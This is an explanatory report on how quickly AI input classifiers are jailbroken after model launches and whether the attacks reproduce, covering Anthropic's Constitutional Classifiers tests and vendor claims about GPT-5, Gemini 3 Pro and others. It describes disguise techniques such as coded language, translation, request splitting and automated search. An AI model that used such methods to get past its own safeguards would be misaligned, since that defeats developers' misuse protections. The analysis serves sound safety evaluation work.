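# How quickly AI input classifiers are jailbroken around a model's release, and whether the attacks can be reproduced

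## How input classifiers work, and how speed and reproducibility are measured

An input classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that reads what a user sends to a large language model and blocks the request if it looks dangerous. Developers of the strongest models use these classifiers to keep people from getting help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and with cyberattacks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI system to do something its safeguards should have blocked. People look for jailbreaks after every major launch, and sometimes before.

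Reports of a jailbreak usually include how long after release it happened, whether minutes, hours or days. Developers also publish times, typically a large number of hours of red-teaming (authorised attempts to break a system's safeguards to find their weaknesses) without a serious failure. Whether these figures conflict depends on what each one measures and whether the jailbreak can be reproduced.

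### The path of a request

When a user asks a guarded model how to make a nerve agent, the input classifier reads the message first. The classifier is often a language model retrained only to score text for danger. A score above a set threshold stops the request, and the user sees a refusal or an answer from a weaker model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes passing requests to a weaker model in this way.

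A message that passes the input classifier goes to the main model. Refusal training has taught this model to decline dangerous requests, so it may still refuse. If it starts to answer, an output classifier reads the answer as it appears. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced Anthropic's system of the same name, in which the output classifier updates its score at every token (a word or piece of a word) and can stop the answer mid-sentence.

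In the last layer, the developer reviews an account's history for signs of misuse after the exchange is over. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a careful, hypothetical developer might do this. The developer suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account, and a human reviewer reports the worst cases to the authorities. Identity checks make it hard for a banned user to return under a new name. The developer also runs a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for reporting working attacks) and retrains its classifiers every 24 hours on any jailbreaks that have been found.

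Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer contributes by running a random tenth of their red-teamers' prompts against versions of the system with parts removed. With refusal training alone, about 14% of the prompts obtained a harmful answer. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The input classifier accounted for most of the reduction, but the result somewhat overstates its effectiveness because the classifiers were an early prototype, so strict that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and because the prompts came from people attacking the complete system, who would presumably have written different ones against a model without classifiers.

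### One message, two jobs

A single-turn attack puts the whole jailbreak into one message, with no earlier conversation to prepare the ground. The same words therefore have two jobs. They have to look harmless to the classifier, and they have to carry the forbidden question to the main model clearly enough that it understands, agrees and gives a good answer. Where there is an output classifier, the answer has to look harmless too. The chance of success is a product:

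P(success) = P(message passes) × P(useful answer, given that it passed) × P(answer gets through, given both)

An attacker who raises the first factor tends to lower the second. A disguise heavy enough to hide the request from the classifier may also keep the model from understanding the request, or lead it to answer a different, harmless question.

Attackers disguise their requests in a few broad ways. Kumari, in *Explained*, a November 2026 article for the Indian newspaper Business Standard, lists role-play, coded language, odd spellings, translation and splitting a task into small steps. She also lists working up to the request gradually over several exchanges, which is not a single-turn attack.

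Disguising a harmful question can make it less likely to get a harmful answer. Sharma and colleagues ran the red-teamers' prompts against a version of the model with no safety training, which answers whatever anyone asks, and only about 16% of the prompts obtained a harmful answer. They think this is probably because the red-teamers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards, so most of the prompts were no longer requests for the dangerous information.

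*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a translation attack, which put harmful requests into rarely used languages, sent them to three small open models and translated the replies back into English. The attack succeeded on 96.0% of requests when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but on 2.7% when another language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. The researchers read the 50 final replies from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back. None of the models had a classifier in front, so the experiment tests whether the attack gets a real answer, not whether it gets past a classifier.

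Researchers call the loss of quality the jailbreak tax, a term from Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*. It is hard to grade an answer about weapons, so they made models refuse harmless subjects such as school mathematics, jailbroke them, and checked the sums. The tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

tax = (accuracy without safeguards − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy without safeguards

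The drop in accuracy reached 92% for some attacks and was close to zero for others that got past refusals about as well. It varied similarly for disguises aimed at classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried two of these on Claude Opus 4, and the model's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other.

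Defenders probably should not count on this tax, because it shrinks as models improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. A more capable model can decode a disguised request that would confuse a weaker one. The attack that worked best against Anthropic's deployed classifiers reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%. All five benchmarks used multiple-choice questions, which a confused model can handle better than a long project, and in a preliminary test on a task with many steps the average loss was 40%. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, still advise developers to leave the tax out of their safety arguments, even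 though including it would be convenient for their employer.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on input filters that holds if time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that nobody can solve without a set amount of computing time. Under that assumption, there are language models for which no filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones if it runs much faster than the model and can query the model but not look inside it. The paper acknowledges that the model it constructs may behave in a contrived way. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that such filters work for every model, but leaves open how well any particular classifier does.

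### Why developers do not simply make the classifier stricter

Lowering the threshold would catch more disguised requests, but dangerous requests are so rare that almost all the requests a stricter classifier blocks would be harmless. For example, suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. The classifier detects 95% of the dangerous ones, and its rate of false positives (harmless requests that it wrongly blocks) is 0.1%.

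| | Blocked | Let through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 dangerous requests | 95 | 5 |
| 9,999,900 harmless requests | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 |

Even though this is a good classifier, fewer than one in a hundred of the requests it blocks are dangerous. If the developer tightens it until it detects 99% of dangerous requests, and the false positive rate rises to 1%, it catches four more dangerous requests a day but wrongly blocks about 90,000 more harmless ones.

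Published refusal rates cover a similar range. The prototype in Sharma and colleagues' red-teaming refused about 44% of traffic, too much for a commercial product. A later version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, and Cunningham and colleagues' system refused 0.05% of real traffic. At 10 million requests a day, the prototype would refuse about 4.4 million, the later version would add 38,000 refusals, and Cunningham and colleagues' system would refuse 5,000. Sharma and colleagues found the increase in wrong refusals more noticeable on chemistry questions, so a chemistry student will be wrongly refused more often than someone planning a holiday.

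Developers also block a band of probably harmless requests, called the safety margin, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and later moved the classifier's boundary to block fewer harmless biology questions.

The number of hours a classifier withstood attack means little without its refusal rate, because a classifier that refused everything would never be jailbroken. The content an attack obtains also matters. An attack that reaches only into the safety margin has technically got past the classifier, but what it obtained was probably harmless.

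### Ways of measuring speed

Discovery time is the effort or calendar time people spend before they find the first working jailbreak. It can mean at least four quantities, and reports often give one without saying which.

Calendar time since launch is the easiest measure of speed to report and for others to check, but it depends heavily on how many people are attacking the model and when they started. A popular model attracts thousands of attackers on its first evening. Some of them may have had access before release or may reuse a technique from the previous model, in which case their work started long before launch.

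Skilled person-hours better reflect a safeguard's purpose, which is to make misuse take more effort than it is worth. Clymer and colleagues base their method on this measure, with each red-teamer producing a curve that relates the time spent evading safeguards to the number of harmful requests fulfilled. A curve is more informative than a single time because it shows whether the tenth answer takes as much work as the first or almost none. The researchers keep account bans out of the main test because red-teamers who keep getting locked out spend less time searching for attacks, and the results become erratic. Instead, the developer tells red-teamers when they would have been banned and adds time to their scores. A separate team that tries to get around the identity checks estimates how much time to add.

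Hours are hard to count, though. Sharma and colleagues divided their usage logs into fixed-length blocks, counted the blocks in which each participant was active, and calibrated the total against participants' self-reported hours. Their best estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, but they warn that the self-reports may have pushed the estimate up. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary is close to the bottom of that interval.

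Logs record the number of queries exactly, which makes it an attractive measure. Its weakness is that someone using a script can send far more queries in the same time than someone typing them. Query counts and hours can also lead to different conclusions about how strong a system is. Cunningham and colleagues counted serious finds, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One of their systems had two such finds in 226,000 queries and another had five in 569,000. The two systems look equally strong by this measure, with rates of 0.00885 and 0.00878 finds per thousand queries. But the second looks weaker when measured in hours, because finds took 33 hours on average, less than on the first, where one of the two took 100 hours. Neither comparison is firm, because there were so few finds and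 some of the questions and payments changed between the two tests.

Measuring the cost of a jailbreak in money combines labour, queries and computing in one figure that can be compared with an attacker's budget. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, does this in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which gives the average cost of finding one universal jailbreak (one technique that unblocks a whole class of forbidden requests) by random search. Where the search found none, the chart gives a statistical lower bound instead. A skilled attacker would not search at random, so this figure is probably better for ranking models than for predicting what a real attack would cost. Black-market prices are another measure. Clymer and colleagues define a novice attacker as someone with less than $30,000 to spend, and their hypothetical developer buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price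 drops to what such a novice might conceivably pay.

Figures such as "30 minutes" and "3,000 hours" measure different things, so comparing them directly doesn't show how strong a classifier is. A report of 30 minutes is normally one person's time to one success. It excludes everyone who tried and failed, as well as any practice the successful person already had, and it may not specify how much the success unlocked. The 3,000 hours in Sharma and colleagues' test are the total for an estimated 183 active participants. Their target was demanding: one jailbreak that produced detailed answers to ten set questions. Nobody reached it, so the figure is a lower bound on the discovery time for that target.

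A system can be jailbroken soon after release and still take many person-hours of effort per jailbreak. Suppose 1,000 people each spend half an hour trying to jailbreak a new model on the night of its launch, and one succeeds. A newspaper could correctly report that the model was jailbroken in 30 minutes, and the developer could correctly report one jailbreak in 500 person-hours.

### Five senses of "reproducible"

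A claim that a jailbreak "works" can mean that the same prompt succeeds when repeated, or that the technique also succeeds on other forbidden questions, on other models, when other people use it, or after the developer has attempted a fix. An attack can pass some of these tests and fail the rest.

**The same prompt tried again.** Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may succeed later. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

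1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 5% and n = 20, this gives 64%. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which a 1% chance of success per try becomes about a 60% chance of at least one success in 90 tries. They also sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, an old open model, 100 times each. Every request succeeded at least once when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success. Half did under a stricter grader, and some of the replies were incoherent or off topic.

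The formula may not hold when a classifier screens requests before they reach the model. If the classifier always gives the same text the same score, resending a blocked prompt achieves little. Repeating a prompt helps only against the layers behind the classifier, where results can vary. An attacker can reword the request instead. The invented classifier above misses 5% of dangerous requests, so 20 rewordings would give the same 64% chance of getting at least one past it if the misses were independent. They are probably not, since rewordings of one idea resemble each other. The attacker would also trigger about 19 blocks, the sort of pattern that later account reviews are meant to detect.

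Research papers usually report attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that obtain a harmful answer or the share of forbidden questions on which at least one attempt does. The second figure rises with the number of attempts, even if the attack itself is no better. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) point out that the usual scoring counts a prompt that works once in ten tries the same as one that works every time. When they had an automated grader judge each attack ten times and counted a success only if all ten verdicts were "harmful", success rates dropped by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop vanished when they switched off the randomness in the grader, so the inconsistency in their experiments came from the grading. Some apparent failures to reproduce a jailbreak may have the same cause.

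A jailbreak that works on one forbidden question may not work on others. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else, while a universal one unblocks a whole class. Breadth matters most for harmful projects with many steps. If a technique gets full answers to 60% of questions, and the steps are independent, it supplies every answer for a ten-step project only 0.6% of the time. Definitions of "universal" differ, so the same attack could qualify in one paper but not in another. Sharma and colleagues require an attack to work on the vast majority of questions in a field, Cunningham and colleagues require a majority, and Clymer and colleagues require the same responses that unrestricted access would give.

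An attack that works on one model may succeed much less often on another. Under the stricter grader in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, one persuasion-based method succeeded on all 50 requests with the open model Vicuna, on 36% with Qwen3 and on 22% with Llama 2. When a classifier guards the model, an attack may exploit the classifier, the model, or the particular combination of the two. A disguise that gets past a company's classifier might still work when the company puts the same classifier in front of its next model, and the calendar time to the first jailbreak could then be very short.

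Whether other people can reproduce a jailbreak depends on how easily they can get the technique and how much effort and skill it takes to use. Anthropic's draft scheme for rating jailbreaks scores these two things separately. A secret prompt that works for anybody poses a different risk from a public method that only an expert can use. Secrecy also stops outsiders from checking whether a technique works as claimed. Publication helps, but it does not always include working code. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild 30 published attacks with the original models, data and settings. Official implementations were available for 22 of them, and the researchers had only the text of the paper for the other 8.

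A developer can replace a classifier overnight without changing the model's name. If an outsider tries a reported jailbreak a week later and it fails, the original claim may have been false, the attack may have succeeded by chance, or it may have worked reliably until the developer fixed the classifier. Unlike a typical screenshot, dated logs of the original attempts can help distinguish these cases. Anthropic says a retrained classifier blocks one reported technique against Fable 5 in over 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't show how well the classifier blocks close variants.

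## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers in a bounty, a public demonstration and a second version

Constitutional Classifiers are named after a constitution, here a written list of subjects to block or allow. Anthropic first tested them in a private bug bounty, where outsiders found no universal jailbreak in two months. It then opened a similar system to the public, and a team found a universal jailbreak within a week. Anthropic has since rebuilt the classifiers and tested them again.

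### Training from a written list

Sharma and colleagues published a constitution for chemical weapons that prohibits help with acquiring restricted chemicals, producing them and turning them into weapons. It allows high-school chemistry, common medicines and cleaning products. In Anthropic's example, the classifiers should allow a recipe for mustard but block a recipe for mustard gas.

A version of Claude without safety training expands this short list into training examples by writing requests on each subject, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers then vary the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add ordinary harmless conversations from contractors. For the bounty, they also had a model write new attacks from descriptions of old ones.

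The input classifier is a language model retrained on these examples to judge a whole message. The output classifier has a harder job, because it has to judge an answer before the answer is finished. Its score at each token is an estimate of

P(the complete answer is harmful | the tokens so far)

The classifier cannot resume an answer once it has stopped it, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate so far. Training on that maximum alone can be unstable, since each example then corrects the classifier at only one token. The researchers therefore start by training on the estimate at every token and shift gradually to the running maximum. In a later check on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, the output classifier stopped 1.17% of them only after harmful information had appeared.

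Adding examples generated from the list of allowed subjects improved the classifiers' robustness by over 40%, even though the training data already included ordinary harmless conversations. A classifier that misclassifies household chemistry as weapons chemistry needs a lenient threshold to keep false positives down, which lets more attacks through.

### The private bounty

Anthropic announced the bounty in August 2024. HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, handled the reports. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company at the time had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output. The programme was invitation-only, and Anthropic said it would count a jailbreak as universal if the jailbreak got the model to answer a set number of harmful questions.

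About 800 people applied. Claude 3 Opus scored their applications for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405 people, including a few it had recruited in other ways. Most had some jailbreaking experience. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

Over two months, participants in Anthropic's bounty tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic told them how the defence was built and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions it got the model to answer. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

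To grade a jailbroken answer, the researchers first had a model without safeguards answer the same question and turned the main points of its answers into a checklist. Another model counted how many of these points the jailbroken answer covered. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. On one question the unguarded model averaged 9.2 points out of 12, so five points were enough. Participants learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

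HackerOne received 113 reports, and the researchers set aside 28 that were off topic, inapplicable or superseded. Even when answers needed only half the detail the unguarded model gave, no report contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. When answers needed as much detail as that model gave, no report contained more than five, and the most successful participant got six across all of their reports. Success also varied by question. At half the detail, four reports contained an answer to the hardest question and more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest.

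Even these partial successes probably overstate what participants obtained. In many of the best-scoring reports, participants had replaced dangerous terms with vaguer ones, and the model had given general technical information that happened to match points on the checklist. Others contained very long answers, which scored points because of their length. Sharma and colleagues conclude that participants were mostly exploiting weaknesses in the grading rather than in the classifiers. That is a fair reading of the examples they print, but it also means the grader was too crude to measure precisely how much dangerous information got out.

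The researchers verified the better reports by retrieving the original exchanges from their logs and grading them again. This confirmed that the model had given the answers, but not whether the same prompts would work again, so the published pass rates describe prompts that worked at least once.

One report did appear to be universal, because a programming error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output classifier had flagged the answer. The researchers excluded it because the classifier had made the right decision. For a user, the result would still have been the same as if the classifier had failed. Cunningham and colleagues later listed such bugs among the lessons of their own testing.

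### Why the headline says 3,000 hours

The paper's mean estimate of the time spent on red-teaming is 4,720 hours. Its summary gives a more cautious figure of over 3,000 hours, which holds even at the bottom of the 90% confidence interval.

The interval is wide because the researchers had self-reported hours from only 69 participants to calibrate their estimate. They tested the calibration by repeatedly fitting it to 45 of the respondents and predicting the total hours of the other 24. The usual statistical procedure gave intervals that were much too narrow. To contain the true total 90% of the time, an interval had to run from about the 0.05th to the 99.95th percentile of the simulated estimates. Automated queries had little effect on the estimate, which changed by less than 150 hours when the researchers excluded queries sent faster than a person could type them.

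At the mean estimate, each active participant spent about 26 hours on the task and the bounty paid about $20 per hour, which is low for skilled security work. Participants could also collect a payment as soon as an answer reached half the detail, so they had little reason to improve an attack further. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people with stronger incentives might have found more powerful attacks.

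They also tried to translate the result into protection against a real project. Their model assumes that someone completes each step of the project with 95% probability when given a full answer, and with 50% probability when given half the detail. They generously credit an attacker with the best participant's combined results, which means full answers to 60% of the questions and partial answers to the rest. The chance of completing one step is then

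0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

compared with 0.95 for someone using an unguarded model. For a project of 50 steps, the paper reports that the classifiers reduce the chance of success by a factor of about 100,000. Multiplying out the stated probabilities gives about 36,000, which is still enormous. But for a project of ten steps, the same calculation gives a factor of only eight. The large number comes mostly from assuming a long project in which each step succeeds or fails independently and nobody recovers from a mistake. The researchers call the model illustrative, and note that real attackers could ask further questions when something went wrong.

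### Making the prototype usable

The prototype from the bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues give no figure for how much computing it used, but Anthropic describes the amount as high. Both classifiers were retrained copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they were guarding, so every exchange passed through several models of that size.

Before the public demonstration, the researchers built new classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. They greatly expanded the list of allowed subjects, reset the thresholds, and used more training examples, with more variety among them. They dropped the automatically generated attacks because the supposedly harmless examples that came with them were too close to the forbidden subjects and confused the classifier.

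The new system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, which is not a statistically significant increase. It used an estimated 23.7% more compute than running the model alone.

The 0.38 points and the prototype's 44% are not directly comparable, because the new classifiers covered only chemical weapons, while the prototype also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When the researchers trained an improved system on the prototype's broader constitution, it refused about 1.74% of traffic, which is the fairer comparison and still a very large improvement. On chemistry, the new classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of a set of very difficult questions, compared with 1.5% of an easier set.

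The evidence that the cheaper system was still robust came from synthetic attacks. Sharma and colleagues generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time against Claude without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. No single type of disguise worked on all ten test questions. The attacks included some techniques that were not in the classifiers' training data, but they were fixed in advance, whereas a person can study a failed attempt and try something else.

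### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by Constitutional Classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons, and an automated grader decided whether an answer was detailed enough to pass.

Anthropic reports that 339 people took part, spending about 3,700 hours in total on more than 300,000 chats. Its chart also gives 339 as the number who passed the first question, so the count may leave out people who tried but never passed it. If so, the total effort was somewhat larger.

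Anthropic offered no prize at first. On 5 February, it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all the levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days.

Anthropic judged that one of the four, a team of two people, had a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline, because the technique needed substantial changes for some questions and the participant had to supply parts of the final answer. The other two got detailed answers to every question, but their techniques did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, including extra prizes for the two who had won neither advertised prize.

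All four got the same eight answers, but they differed in whether their technique could be reused. A technique that has to be rebuilt for each question takes more work per answer and is harder to pass on to someone with less skill. This difference matters little to someone who needs only those eight answers.

The grader refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and about 10% of those for the fourth question. After reviewing its records, Anthropic estimated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if regraded. It regraded the work of two participants who had stopped at the last level, and the number of winners stayed at four.

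The demonstration ruled out the most optimistic interpretation of the bounty, that a system of this kind might have no universal jailbreak. The two results are otherwise compatible. If people found universal jailbreaks at an average rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would still find none in 4,720 hours of testing about 28% of the time, so the lack of one in the bounty was weaker evidence of robustness than the number of hours suggested.

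The bounty and the demonstration also differed in ways that make it hard to say how much robustness Anthropic had given up. The demonstration used eight questions instead of ten, all from one field. Its classifiers were probably far less strict than the bounty's prototype, which had blocked almost half of all requests. Its participants got immediate feedback from the grader, while those in the bounty had to submit a report and could retry only once.

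Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier than a real attack, because someone who wanted a weapon could test an answer only by following it, which is slow and difficult. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it would watch for accounts that repeatedly triggered them and retrain against new techniques. Both points are reasonable, but safety would then depend partly on how quickly Anthropic noticed an attack, which neither the bounty nor the demonstration measured.

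The original design did worse in a later campaign. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated system guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues report 13 serious vulnerabilities in a system with separate input and output classifiers on that model. Four of these got the model to answer all eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The people who found those four reported taking 27 hours on average. That average leaves out everyone who failed, but a skilled person could apparently find a universal jailbreak in less than a normal working week.

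When Anthropic announced the second version in January 2026, it reported a single universal jailbreak of the first generation, so readers of the announcement could easily miss these four.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

In the first design, the input classifier checked only the request and the output classifier checked only the answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this separation by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the request.

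Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the request first and then reads the answer together with the request as the model writes. An answer about food flavourings looks harmless by itself, but not after a message that has made "food flavourings" a code for something else. This classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the old pair of classifiers, because a larger model had to read the answers.

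To save computing, the researchers put a lighter classifier in front of the better one. The first classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% to the second for a decision. Because the first classifier refuses nothing, it can flag traffic more readily. A false alarm at this stage uses a little extra computing, and the user never notices.

In the final version, a linear probe does this first check. While a language model reads and writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text internally. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

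P(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are learned in training, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one pair of open models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token and a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion.

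A single odd word can produce a high score, so the probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens. If the average is high enough, the system runs a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. About 5.5% of traffic reaches the classifier.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did almost as well as the Haiku classifier, and the two together did better than either alone. They tended to make different mistakes, so an attack that got past one often failed against the other. Anthropic says that a model's internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. That may be right, but these exchanges don't test it, because they were recorded before the probe existed and so weren't written to deceive it.

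Human red-teaming of the complete system was a better test. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that red-teamers spent 1,736 hours on it, with rewards of up to $35,000. The red-teamers found one serious attack, which took 30 hours to find. Here and in the table, which compares the four designs, an attack is serious if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Nobody got answers to all eight at that level.

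| Design | Model guarded | Red-team queries | Serious finds | Finds per 1,000 queries | Traffic refused | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
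| Final version with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest result is that the final version needs about 3.5% of the computing that the old design needed. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The evidence on robustness is thinner. If the final version were only as robust as the old design, 198,000 queries would produce between three and four serious finds on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. If it were only as robust as the two-stage design, that chance would be nearly half. So the final version is probably more robust than the old one, but these figures don't establish that the probe made it more robust than the design just before it. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that 30 hours is the longest minimum time to a serious find for any of the four systems. This is weak support,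 because the fastest of 13 finds will usually be quicker than a single find even if the systems are equally robust.

Anthropic announced an 87% drop in refusals, comparing the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points in the first paper. But Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of 0.073% for the old design in use, which makes the drop about a third. The exchange classifier and the two-stage design both refused slightly less often than the final version. All of these rates are so low that few ordinary users would notice the difference.

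Accounts of the second version also describe different systems. The conference abstract by Cunningham and colleagues reports a 5.4-fold reduction in cost, a 0.036% refusal rate and over 560,000 red-teaming queries for the two-stage design, although it also calls that design production-grade.

The claim that no universal jailbreak succeeded is weaker for the two-stage design than for the final version. For the final version, it means that nobody got answers to all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model's. For the two-stage design, the answers had to be about as detailed as an unguarded model's to count, which is much harder to achieve. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design, with substantial effort and automated tools.

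The bounty had therefore missed attacks that better-equipped people could find. Anthropic now runs it as a continuing programme that covers universal jailbreaks of its deployed systems and gives people a legitimate place to report ones that are already public. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that an automated search defeated both Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. It also reports that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the method, even with the institute's help.

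## Claims of a jailbreak within minutes or days of launch, from Claude Opus 4 to Grok 4.5

The four participants who got all eight forbidden answers in Anthropic's public demonstration each needed at least 33 hours of work and averaged 50, according to the company's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Security firms and independent researchers have claimed much faster jailbreaks of newly launched models, after a day, half an hour or even five minutes.

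Part of the difference comes from how many questions a jailbreak has to answer. By Anthropic's count, only four of the 339 participants who passed the first question went on to answer all eight. Posting a single forbidden answer on launch day is comparable to passing only the first question. Extending a technique to new questions was slow even for the winners, who needed at least three more hours to get the eighth answer after the seventh.

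### Who makes the claims

FAR.AI reported a jailbreak of Claude Opus 4 when Anthropic released the model in May 2025. It depends on donors, and its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) opens with the vulnerabilities it found in Opus 4 and GPT-5 and ends with an appeal for money. A researcher known as Pliny the Liberator also got past Opus 4's safeguards on its first day, according to *Claude 4 You*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. In July 2026, Pliny claimed a similar jailbreak of xAI's Grok 4.5.

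OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and at least three firms said they had jailbroken it within about a day. Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025) describes two of them, SPLX and NeuralTrust, as security vendors. The third, Tenable (2025), made its claim in a blog post that ends by recommending a Tenable product for companies whose staff use AI.

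AIM Intelligence, a company in Seoul, made the two fastest claims. Android Authority's *Google's Gemini 3 jailbroken in minutes, and the fallout is alarming* (2025) relays the company's claim that its researchers got past the safeguards of Google's Gemini 3 Pro in five minutes. The second claim comes from the company's own press release, *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes* (2026). AIM Intelligence sells automated red-teaming and real-time guardrails, which are the same general kind of safeguard as a classifier. It names OpenAI, a competitor of both Google and Anthropic, among its partners and clients.

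Nearly all of these claimants gain something when a new model looks unsafe, which is a reason to ask for the details that would let someone else check their claims. The claims may still be true, since people who sell security tests are also the most likely to have the skill and time to run them. The table lists what is known and leaves cells empty where nothing is.

| | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro (December 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Grok 4.5 (July 2026) |
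| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claimant | FAR.AI | NeuralTrust, SPLX, Tenable | AIM Intelligence | AIM Intelligence | Pliny the Liberator |
| Business | Research funded by donors | Security products | Red-teaming and guardrails | Red-teaming and guardrails | |
| Time claimed | 6 hours | About a day | 5 minutes or less | 30 minutes | |
| Start of the clock | Start of the test | Release | Probably start of the test | Release, as worded | |
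| Topic | Chemical weapons | Mainly petrol bombs | Smallpox, sarin, explosives | Smallpox, anthrax, sarin | |
| Input classifier for that topic | Yes, but not the strongest | Probably not | | Probably | |
| One message or a conversation | Conversation | Conversation (two of the firms) | | | |
| Forbidden questions | Several | One each (two of the firms) | At least three | At least three | |
| Tries | | Over 1,000 test attacks (SPLX) | | | |
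| Reproduced by others | | Similar results with other techniques | | | |
| Developer's answer | Outside the strongest protections | Says it keeps improving safeguards | | | |
| Status | Not disputed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

### When the clock started

AIM Intelligence says it bypassed Opus 4.6 "in just 30 minutes following its release on February 6". Read literally, this means within half an hour of launch, but the headline would fit a half-hour attack on a later day equally well. The company did not announce the result until 11 February.

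The five minutes reported for Gemini 3 Pro are almost certainly the time spent on the jailbreak rather than the time since launch. Google began rolling the model out in November, and Android Authority reported the claim on 1 December. Notebookcheck, a technology site, describes the test as an internal experiment. FAR.AI's six hours for Opus 4 were also time spent testing, and it is unclear how many people took part.

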